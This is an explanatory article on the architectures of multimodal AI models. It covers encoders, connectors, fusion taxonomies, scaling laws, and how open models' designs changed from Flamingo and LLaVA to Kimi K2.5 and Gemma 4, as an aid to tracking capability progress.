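# Tracking the Architectures of Frontier Multimodal Models to Monitor AI Capability Progress

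## What is a multimodal model made of, and what counts as its architecture?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. A model's architecture is its fixed design, meaning its parts and the way data flows between them. Engineers choose the architecture before training, and training then sets the weights (or parameters), which are the adjustable numbers inside those parts. Large models have billions of weights.

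Developers release too many multimodal models each year for someone who follows AI progress to study each one from scratch, but sorting them into a few design categories makes the job easier. If most new models fall into known categories, a move by several developers from one category to another stands out, and it may be a sign that models are about to gain a new ability. *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures* (Wadekar, Chaurasia et al., 2024) sorts models into four types for this purpose, because the number of models had made design trends hard to monitor. How useful such categories are for tracking progress depends on what the parts of a model do and how much of its ability comes from sources other than those parts.

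### From a picture to an answer

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a street and asks what colour the bus is. A tokenizer, a small program that runs before the model, splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries for Gemma 4, a family of openly released models from Google DeepMind. The model then replaces each token with the vector (a list of numbers) it has learned for that entry.

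A photograph has no words to look up, so *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut images into square patches and treated them like words. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives HW/P² patches. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) used images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives 16 patches along each side and 256 in total. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to produce a vector of the length the network works with, and adds information about the patch's position in the image.

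In many designs the patches then go through an encoder, a separate network that turns an image or a sound into vectors before the main model receives it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple example, LLaVA, which combines two existing networks, the image encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna. The encoder g turns the image X into feature vectors Z = g(X). Vicuna cannot use these directly because it has only received word vectors before, so LLaVA adds a connector, a small trained module that fits the encoder's output to the language model's input. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix W, and the adapted vectors are H = W·Z. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, then trained W and Vicuna together, leaving the encoder's weights unchanged.

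The street photograph is now 256 vectors, each the same length as a word vector. They join the question's vectors in one sequence, and the language model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on such models, summarizes the process as encoding, reasoning and decoding.

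The number of image tokens can be smaller than the number of patches, which reduces computation in the main model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 cuts an 896 by 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring results until 256 tokens remain. The connector in Qwen3-VL, a model family from Alibaba's Qwen team, compresses each two-by-two block of features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

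Some recent models have no separate encoder. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the developers replaced a vision encoder of 550 million parameters with a single matrix of 35 million, which projects patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the main model. They handled sound the same way, with a projection that turns 40 milliseconds of audio, or 640 numbers, into one vector. The other Gemma 4 models kept their vision encoders, so one product name covers two architectures. The term "encoder-free" is also inexact. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as encoder-free, although Inkling passes each patch through a small four-layer network. As the paper's title states, such models learn implicit encoders, meaning that during training their weights can take over the job of a separate encoder.

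Developers can also convert an image into discrete tokens, each drawn from a fixed visual vocabulary. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Apertus 1.5*, which extends a Swiss family of text models to images and sound. They added 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to a text vocabulary of 131,072 entries, and the language model looks up all of them in the same table of vectors. They converted the training images once, in advance, so no image encoder runs inside the language model.

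Xu and colleagues describe the architecture of Apertus as unchanged, although the model gained two modalities. This is accurate for the core language model but not for the whole path from pixels to answer, which now includes an image tokenizer. Classifying models by how they take in images requires a broader definition of architecture that includes tokenizers, encoders and connectors.

### Inside the transformer

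The main model in all these examples is a transformer, the network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It is a stack of layers, each combining attention with a feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. For every position the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how relevant the second position is to the first. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, to keep them from growing too large. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the value vectors with those weights:

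Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values for all positions, stacked into matrices. In the street example, large weights on the patches showing the bus would carry information about its colour to the position where the model generates its answer.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. LLaVA uses self-attention on a sequence that contains both image and text vectors. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. This lets a designer keep the image vectors out of the text sequence and insert cross-attention layers into the language model so that the text positions can draw on the image. DeepMind's Flamingo does this. Its encoder output first passes through what Wadekar and colleagues call a resampler, which produces a fixed number of vectors regardless of how many it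 receives.

The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (in the original transformer, it sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In Vaswani and colleagues' model, the first matrix expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second shrank it back to 512.

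Many large models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of parallel networks, called experts, from which a small learned router selects a few for each token. Motif 3, a language model, has 384 experts per MoE layer and uses eight for each token, according to *Motif 3* (2026). It has 314 billion parameters in total, but only about 13.2 billion are active, meaning they are used for any given token. The largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion in total and 22 billion active. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines the computation per token, so a single figure for "size" can mislead. A model can use MoE regardless of how images enter it. The Qwen team offers Qwen3-VL both with and without MoE, and the encoder-and-connector layout is the same.

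### Producing images

LLaVA and Apertus 1.5 answer only in text. Models that also produce images mostly use one of two methods.

One way to generate images is to predict discrete image tokens. Developers first train two networks, one that compresses images into entries from a codebook (the visual vocabulary) and one that rebuilds the images from those entries. A transformer then learns to predict the entries one after another, as it does with words, and the second network turns the finished sequence into pixels (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, 2025). Emu3.5's codebook has 131,072 entries (*Emu3.5*, 2025). The method appeals to designers because text and images share one training objective.

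The other method is diffusion, which *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) calls the dominant approach for making images from text. In training, developers add a known amount of random noise to an image and train the network to predict that noise. To make an image, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues trained one transformer that predicts text token by token and makes images in 25 denoising steps using flow matching, a technique closely related to diffusion. Their training objective adds the error on text to three times the error on images.

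Some models combine discrete tokens with diffusion. Emu3.5 predicts discrete tokens but has an optional diffusion decoder for the last stage, and *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes a family of models that denoise discrete tokens over repeated passes. A full description of an architecture therefore has to cover output as well as input. Apertus 1.5, for example, takes in discrete image tokens but cannot generate images.

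### What lies outside the architecture

Two models with the same architecture can differ widely in what they can do, because that also depends on the training data, the amount of computation, the post-training and the software around the model.

Qwen3-VL went through several stages of training after its design was settled, and its encoder, connector and language model kept the same layout throughout. The Qwen team first trained only the connector, on 67 billion tokens. They then trained the whole model on about two trillion tokens in two stages, followed by another 100 billion tokens of very long inputs. Post-training (all training after the main pretraining run) used worked examples of reasoning, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to favour outputs that earn a reward.

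Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on a large range of tasks, although Gopher had used roughly the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Both were ordinary transformers without experts, and they differed mainly in how the team divided the compute between size and data. For MoE models, N is the number of active parameters, and for models with an encoder, Shukor and colleagues add the encoder's computation.

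*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift task performance substantially at the same pretraining compute. Scores can also change when the weights stay the same. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 gains up to 20 points in mathematics when a setting makes it write out its reasoning before it answers. The largest Gemma 4 scores 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, and 26.5% when it can use a search tool. Someone tracking these models who saw only the two scores might suspect a new architecture.

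Size is a borderline part of architecture. The number and width of a model's layers belong to its fixed design, but classifications of multimodal models usually omit them, and size is a separate input in the formulas that predict training results.

### Loss, scaling laws and capability

Those formulas predict loss, the error that training reduces. For text, the loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Researchers average this over many tokens, as in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the average loss from a model's size, data or training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one to more than 400 training runs:

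L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training, and B and β play the same roles for D.

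Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from training runs. For multimodal models without an image encoder, Shukor and colleagues found average values of α = 0.301 and β = 0.335 across their types of data. With these values, halving the size term takes ten times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about eight times as many tokens. The formula has no variable for architecture, so a better design changes the fitted constants, which makes it awkward to compare two designs one constant at a time.

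The compute efficiency gain is the compute a reference design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new design needs to reach the same loss. To take invented figures, if the reference design needs 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.4 and the new design needs 3 × 10²¹, the gain is 3. In the fits of Shukor and colleagues, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is compute, so three times the compute lowers loss by only about 5%. A gain of 3 therefore does not make the new model three times as capable.

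The gain can also change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. This comparison covers any change to the training method, including the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. A measured gain can be attributed to the architecture only if the experimenters changed nothing else.

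Capability means performance on tasks, such as reading a chart correctly or fixing a program. Monitors measure it with benchmarks, or with a scale that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Loss is an imperfect guide to capability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance followed a clean linear trend with loss in only 39% of cases. Part of the reason may be that loss counts every token equally, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out, while a task may depend on only a few. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across architectures, if they were pretrained on the same data. Competing developers train on different data, so this finding is of little help in comparing their models.

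## How do researchers sort multimodal models into types?

Most classifications of multimodal models focus on fusion, the point at which a model combines information from different modalities. They leave out training data, compute and size. A model can join image and text vectors before its first layer (early fusion), mix them inside its layers (mid, deep or intermediate fusion), or process each modality separately and combine the results near the end (late fusion). Researchers disagree about which models belong in each category.

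Researchers were already using the fusion terms in different ways before the current models appeared. *Multimodal Classification* (Sleeman, Kapoor and Ghosh, 2021) noted this in a review of systems that assign labels to data such as medical scans and satellite images. It defines early fusion as merging the data before the main learning step. For example, a radiotherapy model might receive a CT scan and a map of the planned radiation doses as two channels of one image. In late fusion, a separate model learns from each modality, and the system combines only their outputs, such as the probability each model assigns to a diagnosis.

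### Four types, from cross-attention to image tokens

Wadekar and colleagues published their classification in May 2024 and offer it as an aid to monitoring. It covers models that use discrete image tokens, a group that three surveys from the same year had left out.

Researchers mainly divide multimodal models into deep fusion models, which combine the modalities inside the main model's layers, and early fusion models, which combine them at the main model's input. Deep fusion models are either Type A, which use standard cross-attention layers, or Type B, which use custom-designed layers. Early fusion models are either Type C, which represent input images as continuous vectors, or Type D, which represent them as discrete tokens.

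Flamingo, which has a resampler and cross-attention layers inside its language model, is a typical Type A model. It belongs to sub-type A.1, in which a cross-attention layer comes before each self-attention layer. In sub-type A.2, the cross-attention layer comes after each self-attention layer, and there is no resampler. VL-T5, a transformer with a separate encoder and decoder, is an A.2 model, but its classification is debatable because its image vectors and text tokens enter the encoder together, so the modalities are already combined at the input. The cross-attention that makes it Type A only connects the encoder and decoder.

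Type B models also combine modalities inside the language model, but through layers that developers designed for the purpose. In sub-type B.1 these layers are variants of attention. CogVLM has two sets of query, key and value matrices in every layer, one for text positions and one for image positions, and a second feed-forward network for images. The image matrices start training with the same values as the language model's own. LLaMA-Adapter-V2 has a gate, a single learned number g that controls how much of the cross-attention result m the model adds to a layer's output h:

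h′ = h + g·m

Sub-type B.2 covers custom layers other than attention. InternLM-XComposer2, for instance, has small extra matrices in each layer that process only image tokens. MoE-LLaVA is also classified as B.2 because its developers took LLaVA, a Type C model, and replaced its feed-forward networks with mixtures of experts. This moves the model from early fusion to deep fusion in the classification, even though images still enter through the encoder and connector as before. A count of models by type would therefore show a change in fusion that did not happen.

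In Type C, the connector's output goes only to the input of the language model, whose internal layers stay largely as they were. LLaVA's path from photograph to answer is the standard case. The sub-types differ in the connector:

- C.1 models use a single matrix or a small feed-forward network. LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL belong here.
- C.2 models use a Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of learned queries that extract information from the encoder's output. It has a second part for processing text. BLIP-2 introduced it.
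- C.3 models use a Perceiver resampler, which has similar learned queries but no text part. Idefics2 is an example. Flamingo has a resampler too, but its output goes to the inner layers, which is why Flamingo is Type A.
- C.4 models, such as MM1 and the first Qwen-VL, use connectors of their developers' own design.

The boundary of Type C is not entirely clear. Wadekar and colleagues define it in their abstract by its modality-specific encoders, and in the main text by continuous input without discrete tokens. These definitions conflict for models such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which takes in continuous vectors but has no encoder. If such models count as Type C, a count of types would not show a move from encoder-based to encoder-free designs.

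Type D models convert every modality into discrete tokens before passing them to the main transformer. In sub-type D.1, which includes LaVIT and CM3Leon, that transformer is a language model. In sub-type D.2, which includes Unified-IO 2 and 4M, it is an encoder-decoder transformer. Unified-IO 2 has a main transformer of about 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion text tokens, a billion image-text pairs and 180 million video clips, among other data. 4M also tokenizes less common inputs, such as depth maps and maps that label each region of an image.

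Developers can train a Type D model to produce images or sound with the same objective they use for text, but some, such as those behind Apertus 1.5, do not.

### The claimed trade-offs

Wadekar and colleagues compare the types on how much training they need, how easily developers can extend them and what they can produce.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Type D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and compute | High | Lower than A | Lowest | Highest |
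| Adding a modality | Hard, because every layer needs new cross-attention | Easier than A, through a gate | Easiest, with a new encoder and connector | Hard, because it needs a new or adapted tokenizer and more training |
| Producing images or sound | Hard to train with the text objective | Hard to train with the text objective | Possible with added output modules, but these have different objectives | One objective for all modalities |
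| Ease of building | Hard; developers must know the language model's inner layers | Hard, for the same reason | Easiest; developers can swap parts | Easier than A and B, harder than C |

These claims come from reading other researchers' papers. Nobody trained the four types on the same data with the same compute and compared the results, and the hardware figures that Wadekar and colleagues collected show that training compute varies widely even within a type. In sub-type C.1, LLaVA took at most 14 hours on eight A100 processors, or about 110 processor-hours, while DeepSeek-VL's 7-billion-parameter version took five days on 512 of the same processors, or about 61,000. LaVIT, a Type D model, took about 10,000 processor-hours including its image tokenizer, a sixth of DeepSeek-VL's total. In Type A, Flamingo's largest version used 1,536 of Google's TPU chips for 15 days, whereas VL-T5 used four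 consumer graphics cards for four days.

Type C models need little training partly because they reuse components that are already trained. LLaVA's 110 hours do not include the earlier training of its encoder, CLIP, or its language model, Vicuna. The developers of Unified-IO 2, by contrast, trained its main transformer from scratch. The first row is better read as evidence that Type C lets developers add vision to an existing language model with little extra training, not that a Type C model would need the least training if every component were trained from scratch.

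The evidence on output is also thin. Wadekar and colleagues describe three routes to an any-to-any model, one that can take in and produce several modalities. Developers can use Type D, as in Unified-IO 2 and 4M. They can attach generators to a Type C model and train the whole system together, as in NExT-GPT and CoDi. Or they can train a Type C model to write text instructions for separate image, audio and video generators, which stay unchanged. ModaVerse takes this last route, and Wadekar and colleagues judge that it performs no better than the others because developers cannot train it end to end.

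The published scores do not clearly favour any of the three types. On FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), ModaVerse scores 11.24, CoDi 11.26 and NExT-GPT 11.28. Unified-IO 2 has a worse FID, at 13.39. However, it scores 81.3 on TIFA, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, against 71.6 for CoDi. CoDi is well ahead in describing audio and video. The models also differ in training data and components, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of type.

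### Depth of fusion and direction of output

A more recent scheme uses similar words for different groups. Siyu An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a roadmap led by researchers at Tencent, define three kinds of fusion by formula. In simplified notation, with m₁ to mₙ for the inputs in each modality:

- Late fusion: G(LLM(P₁(E₁(m₁)), …, Pₙ(Eₙ(mₙ))))
- Mid-fusion: Backbone(C(E₁(m₁), …, Eₙ(mₙ)))
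- Early fusion: Transformer(T(m₁) ∪ … ∪ T(mₙ))

In late fusion, each input passes through its own encoder E and a connector P before it reaches the language model, which is followed by an output module G. LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL are late fusion in this scheme. In mid-fusion, an operator C aligns the encoders' outputs or injects them into the intermediate layers of a joint network. CogVLM, Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 are mid-fusion. Early fusion replaces the separate encoders with a single operator T that maps every modality into one shared space, and one transformer handles the remaining processing. Early-fusion models include Meta's Chameleon, released in 2024, which uses discrete image tokens, and Transfusion, which keeps images continuous.

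The formulas do not separate late fusion from mid-fusion very well, because the operator C can be any alignment step, including LLaVA's connector. When Siyu An and colleagues discuss training, they instead distinguish the two by whether developers update the encoder's weights along with the rest of the model. LLaVA's encoder stays frozen, so LLaVA is late fusion. In mid-fusion models, developers also update the encoder for at least part of training. CogVLM's developers, for example, froze its encoder during pretraining and updated it only during instruction tuning.

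Freezing is a decision about training, however. If LLaVA's developers had also updated CLIP, they would have moved their model from late fusion to mid-fusion without changing any part or connection. To classify a model by this test, researchers therefore need to know its training history as well as its design.

The test groups models in a way that matters to developers, because each group has its own training problems. When an encoder is trained, a learning rate that suits the language model can be too high for it. CogVLM's developers set the encoder's rate to a tenth of the base rate. Early-fusion models can become unstable because all modalities compete in one network. Chameleon diverged after about 20% of training unless its developers normalized the queries and keys in each attention layer.

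Early-fusion models also rely more on separately trained components than the definition suggests. Siyu An and colleagues rule out independent, frozen encoders in their definition, but they report elsewhere that developers train discrete image tokenizers in advance and then freeze them. Chameleon therefore depends on a frozen, separately trained component, though it is a tokenizer and not an encoder.

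Their second axis, which is independent of fusion, is the model's inputs and outputs. Multi-to-text models take in several modalities and answer in text, as Qwen3-VL does. Multi-to-target models produce one kind of output other than text, such as video. Multi-to-multi models take in and produce combinations of modalities, as Chameleon and Emu3.5 do.

The multi-to-multi group splits further by how models represent images. Some convert everything to discrete tokens and train on a single objective. Others preserve the continuous form of images and combine objectives. Transfusion's training loss, for example, is the loss on text plus five times a diffusion loss on images:

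L = L_text + 5·L_diffusion

Siyu An and colleagues apply this axis loosely in places. They list Qwen3-Omni as multi-to-target, although it produces both text and speech. They put a version of the video generator Wan2.2 in the same group, although its only input is text. Still, inputs and outputs are easier to check than fusion, since anyone who uses a model can observe them.

### Sorting by function or by design goal

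*Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (Jisu An, Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveys 125 models from 2021 to 2025 and sorts their connecting parts by function. Projection maps features into the language model's vector space. Abstraction reduces the number of tokens. Semantic embedding adds higher-level information, and cross-attention lets the language model draw on the image inside its layers. The survey sorts by function because one component can do several jobs. For example, some developers use a Q-Former mainly to reduce the number of image tokens, but in InstructBLIP the Q-Former also receives the user's instruction so that it can extract features relevant to the request. Wadekar and colleagues' sub-type C.2 covers both uses.

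Jisu An and colleagues also sort models by fusion level in their survey, and their labels mostly match those of Wadekar and colleagues. The survey classifies LLaVA as early fusion and Flamingo and CogVLM as "intermediate". It adds a hybrid level for models such as CogAgent, in which image features enter at the input and again through cross-attention inside the model. It also classifies models by how they represent modalities (in one shared space, in separate but aligned spaces, or both) and by their number of training stages. An and colleagues ran no experiments, and they left models with unclear architectural details out of their tables. Leaving these models out is sensible for a survey, but the tables therefore cannot represent developers who publish little.

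Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist Multimodal AI*, set aside the place of fusion altogether. They work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and reviewed models that go beyond text and images to inputs such as audio, video and sensor readings. They describe these models by three properties:

- Unifiability is the degree to which a model handles all modalities and tasks in a common form. Perceiver does this for inputs only, Unified-IO does it for inputs and outputs, and Meta-Transformer goes further, with one frozen encoder for 12 kinds of data.
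- Modularity is the degree to which developers can exchange parts. NExT-GPT joins an existing encoder, an existing language model and existing generators for images, sound and video.
- Adaptability is the ease with which a model takes on new tasks or modalities. It depends on training objectives and instruction tuning as well as on design.

Munikoti and colleagues kept these three properties in the journal version of March 2026. The properties are meant to overlap. Meta-Transformer and NExT-GPT each appear under both unifiability and modularity, so someone monitoring AI progress could use the scheme to compare designs but not to count the models of each type.

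### One model, several labels

The schemes define "early" and "late" fusion differently, which is easiest to see by classifying the same models under each one. Shukor and colleagues, mostly at Apple, use a third set of definitions. In early fusion, text tokens and continuous image patches enter one transformer that has almost no modality-specific parameters. In late fusion, the modalities interact later, typically after separate components have processed each one, as in their example of a vision encoder connected to a language model.

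| Model | Wadekar and colleagues | Siyu An and colleagues | Definitions of Shukor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Early (Type C) | Late | Late |
| DeepSeek-VL | Early (Type C) | Late | Late |
| CogVLM | Deep (Type B) | Mid | Late |
| Chameleon | Early (Type D) | Early | Unclear |
| Llama 4 | Early (Type C) | Inconsistent | Late |

Some of these placements are based on the papers' definitions rather than their lists of models. Wadekar and colleagues do not list Chameleon or Llama 4, and the last column applies the Apple definitions to all five models. Chameleon's placement in that column is unclear. It has no conventional encoder, which suggests early fusion, but Shukor and colleagues describe early fusion as working without discrete image tokens, which Chameleon uses.

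Researchers disagree about whether LLaVA uses early or late fusion because they define the model differently. If the model is only the language model, fusion is early, because image vectors are present from its first layer. If the model also includes the image encoder, fusion is late, because the image passes through that entire network before being combined with text. Both descriptions of the data flow are correct, but the difference in terms can lead readers to misapply results. For example, a reader who applied Apple's findings on "early fusion" to the models Wadekar and colleagues call early fusion would be applying them mainly to Type C models, most of which Apple would call late fusion.

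"Deep" and "mid" fusion also mean different things, although CogVLM fits both. Siyu An and colleagues classify Kimi K2.5 as mid-fusion, describing an encoder that turns images into vectors, which then flow through a shared network. That design counts as early fusion under Wadekar and colleagues' main test, which is where the modalities meet.

Developers add to the confusion when they describe their own products. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, says they use "early fusion" of text and vision tokens in a unified backbone. It also describes an improved vision encoder, based on MetaCLIP, which Meta trained separately alongside a frozen Llama model. This design is early fusion under Wadekar and colleagues' definition, because image and text vectors meet at the input of the main model, but not under Apple's. Siyu An and colleagues treat Llama 4 as an example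 of early fusion, although their formula for early fusion has no encoder and they mention Llama 4's vision encoder elsewhere. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later set of notes with nearly the same title, repeats both of Meta's statements, but it relies on Meta's account and so is not independent confirmation.

### Two meanings of "native"

Meta also calls Llama 4 "natively multimodal", but "native" has at least two meanings. Shukor and colleagues define a native multimodal model as one trained from scratch on all its modalities at once, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder. Because this definition covers only how a model is trained, a native model can use either early or late fusion, and they trained both kinds to compare them.

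Siyu An and colleagues call a model native if its design deeply integrates the modalities, which includes mid-fusion and early fusion but not late fusion. Their definition only partly overlaps with Apple's. CogVLM is native by their definition but not by Apple's, because its developers built it from a pretrained language model and encoder. A late-fusion model trained from scratch is native only by Apple's definition.

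Siyu An and colleagues also have trouble applying their own definition. They list Video-LLaVA in their table of native models but later name it, along with LLaVA, as an example of late fusion. The same table includes Qwen3-Omni, whose reinforcement learning they discuss under late fusion. If the people who wrote the definition sort these models both ways, others who use it will probably disagree more.

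Llama 4 shows why the difference matters for monitoring. Meta pretrained the main model jointly on text, images and video, rather than just attaching an encoder to a finished language model. But it trained the vision encoder separately, so Llama 4 is not native in Apple's strict sense. When an announcement calls a model "native", readers can infer that the developer used several modalities early in training, but not that every part of the model began that way. A training report can show whether a model meets Apple's definition.

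### Recording attributes separately

Most of these conflicts disappear if a monitor records each design choice separately. The table below does this for LLaVA, Chameleon and Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025. The Chameleon entries come from Siyu An and colleagues, and the Llama 4 entries come from Meta.

| Attribute | LLaVA | Chameleon (34 billion parameters) | Llama 4 Maverick |
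|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Yes, CLIP | None, but a separate image tokenizer | Yes, based on MetaCLIP |
| Form of image input | Continuous vectors | Discrete tokens from 8,192 image codes | Continuous vectors |
| Place of fusion | Input of the language model | Input of the transformer | Input of the main model |
| Output modalities | Text | Text and images | Text |
| Output method | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction for text and images | Next-token prediction |
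| Joint training | Later, from a finished encoder and language model | From the start, apart from the tokenizer | Joint pretraining of the main model; encoder trained separately |
| Dense or MoE | Dense | Dense | MoE, with 17 of 400 billion parameters active |
| Attention | Self-attention over one sequence of image and text vectors | Self-attention over one sequence, with normalized queries and keys | Self-attention, with some layers that use no position information |

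LLaVA and Llama 4 have the same entries for encoder type, form of input and place of fusion, even though Meta calls Llama 4 "early fusion" and Siyu An and colleagues call LLaVA "late fusion." The two models differ in joint training, the use of experts and attention. Chameleon differs from both in how images enter and in what it can produce. MoE-LLaVA would differ from LLaVA in the row for experts, but not in the place of fusion. Unfreezing an encoder would change only the row for training.

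The drawback is that eight attributes do not form a small set of classes. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 256 combinations, which are harder to follow on a timeline than four types. Some entries also require judgement. Two careful people could disagree about whether Inkling's small four-layer network is an encoder, for example, but the rest of their records would still match. A monitor can form broader groups afterwards, for example by counting all models that produce images. They can also leave an entry blank when a developer has not disclosed the information.

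## How have the architectures of leading models changed since 2022?

The largest openly documented multimodal models of 2026 take in images much as LLaVA did in 2023, through an encoder and a small connector, although a few developers have built models without an encoder. Developers have changed other parts more. Most developers of very large models have redesigned the main network so that each token uses only a fraction of it, and some developers have built models that produce images as well as text. The companies with the strongest models rarely publish their designs, so the documented history mostly covers open models.

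### From cross-attention to connectors

DeepMind introduced Flamingo, a model with up to 80 billion parameters, in 2022. To reuse an already trained language model, its developers kept that model's weights fixed and inserted new cross-attention layers that let it use images. Wadekar and colleagues credit Flamingo's results with encouraging further work on multimodal models. Several groups copied the design, and OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS are open reproductions. However, the new layers contain many weights to train, and adding sound would require even more. Wadekar and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried adding sound to this design by 2024.

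LLaVA's developers avoided both problems by sending the image vectors to the language model's input. They chose a single matrix as the connector because it took little compute to train, which let them test different training data quickly. Many other developers followed. Of the 89 models that Wadekar and colleagues assign to their four types, 60 are Type C, which includes LLaVA. Some developers later changed their approach, though. The IDEFICS team switched from cross-attention to a connector for Idefics2, while the developers of mPLUG-Owl and InternLM-XComposer started with connectors and put custom layers inside the language model in their second versions.

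### Models that also produce images

LLaVA and Flamingo output only text. In 2024, researchers at Meta helped develop two models in which the main network itself generates images, each using a different method.

Chameleon, from May 2024, uses discrete image tokens, so its developers could train the whole network on one objective. But a token from a small vocabulary can carry little detail. Chameleon has 8,192 (2¹³) image codes, so each image token holds at most 13 bits of information. Emu3.5 has 131,072 (2¹⁷) codes, which raises the limit to 17 bits.

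Transfusion, from August 2024, keeps images continuous and generates them by removing noise in steps. Keeping them continuous avoids the loss of detail, but the developers had to balance two training objectives. Siyu An and colleagues say that most recent models that read images and answer in text use continuous input to avoid the same loss.

Developers continued with both methods in 2025. BAGEL, which ByteDance released in May, follows Transfusion in denoising continuous images. Each of its layers has two sets of weights, one for understanding and one for generation, so that the two tasks compete less for the same parameters. It has 14 billion parameters and uses 7 billion for each token. Emu3.5, released in October, has 34.1 billion parameters and extends discrete tokens to video, which it can take as input and generate.

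Meta's own flagship, Llama 4, released in April 2025, instead produces only text. Meta's main changes were joint pretraining and a switch from a dense main network to a mixture of experts. Meta said that joint pretraining let it use large amounts of unlabelled text, images and video, and that a mixture of experts gives better quality than a dense model for the same training compute.

### The models of 2026

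Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has the same three parts as LLaVA: an encoder called MoonViT-3D, a small feed-forward network as the connector, and a language model, Kimi K2. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes one change to the encoder, which now processes video frames in groups of four and averages the results patch by patch. A video up to four times as long therefore fits into the same number of tokens.

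Moonshot mainly changed when it added images to training. In small experiments, its researchers kept the number of text and image tokens fixed and varied the schedule. When images made up 10% of the data from the start, the model scored 43.8 on visual reasoning and 65.7 on reading text in images. When images were added only in the last fifth of training, as half of the data, the scores were 39.0 and 61.5. The report calls the better schedule "early fusion", a term that already had several meanings. Here "early" refers to a point in training rather than a place in the network.

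Moonshot did not fully follow its own finding. It began joint training from an almost finished, text-only version of Kimi K2, which had already trained on nearly 15 trillion text tokens, and then used another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Moonshot therefore added images about halfway through training. It calls the model native, but in the strict sense a native model trains on all its modalities from the start.

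Google DeepMind removed the encoder from the 12-billion-parameter model in its Gemma 4 family. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says this eliminates the need for separate image and sound networks and reduces memory fragmentation. The other Gemma 4 models have frozen encoders, while this one was trained from scratch. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, it scored 69.1, compared with 52.6 for a smaller model with an encoder and 73.8 and 76.9 for two larger ones. That is about what its size would suggest. Because the models also differ in size and training, these scores cannot show how removing the encoder affected performance.

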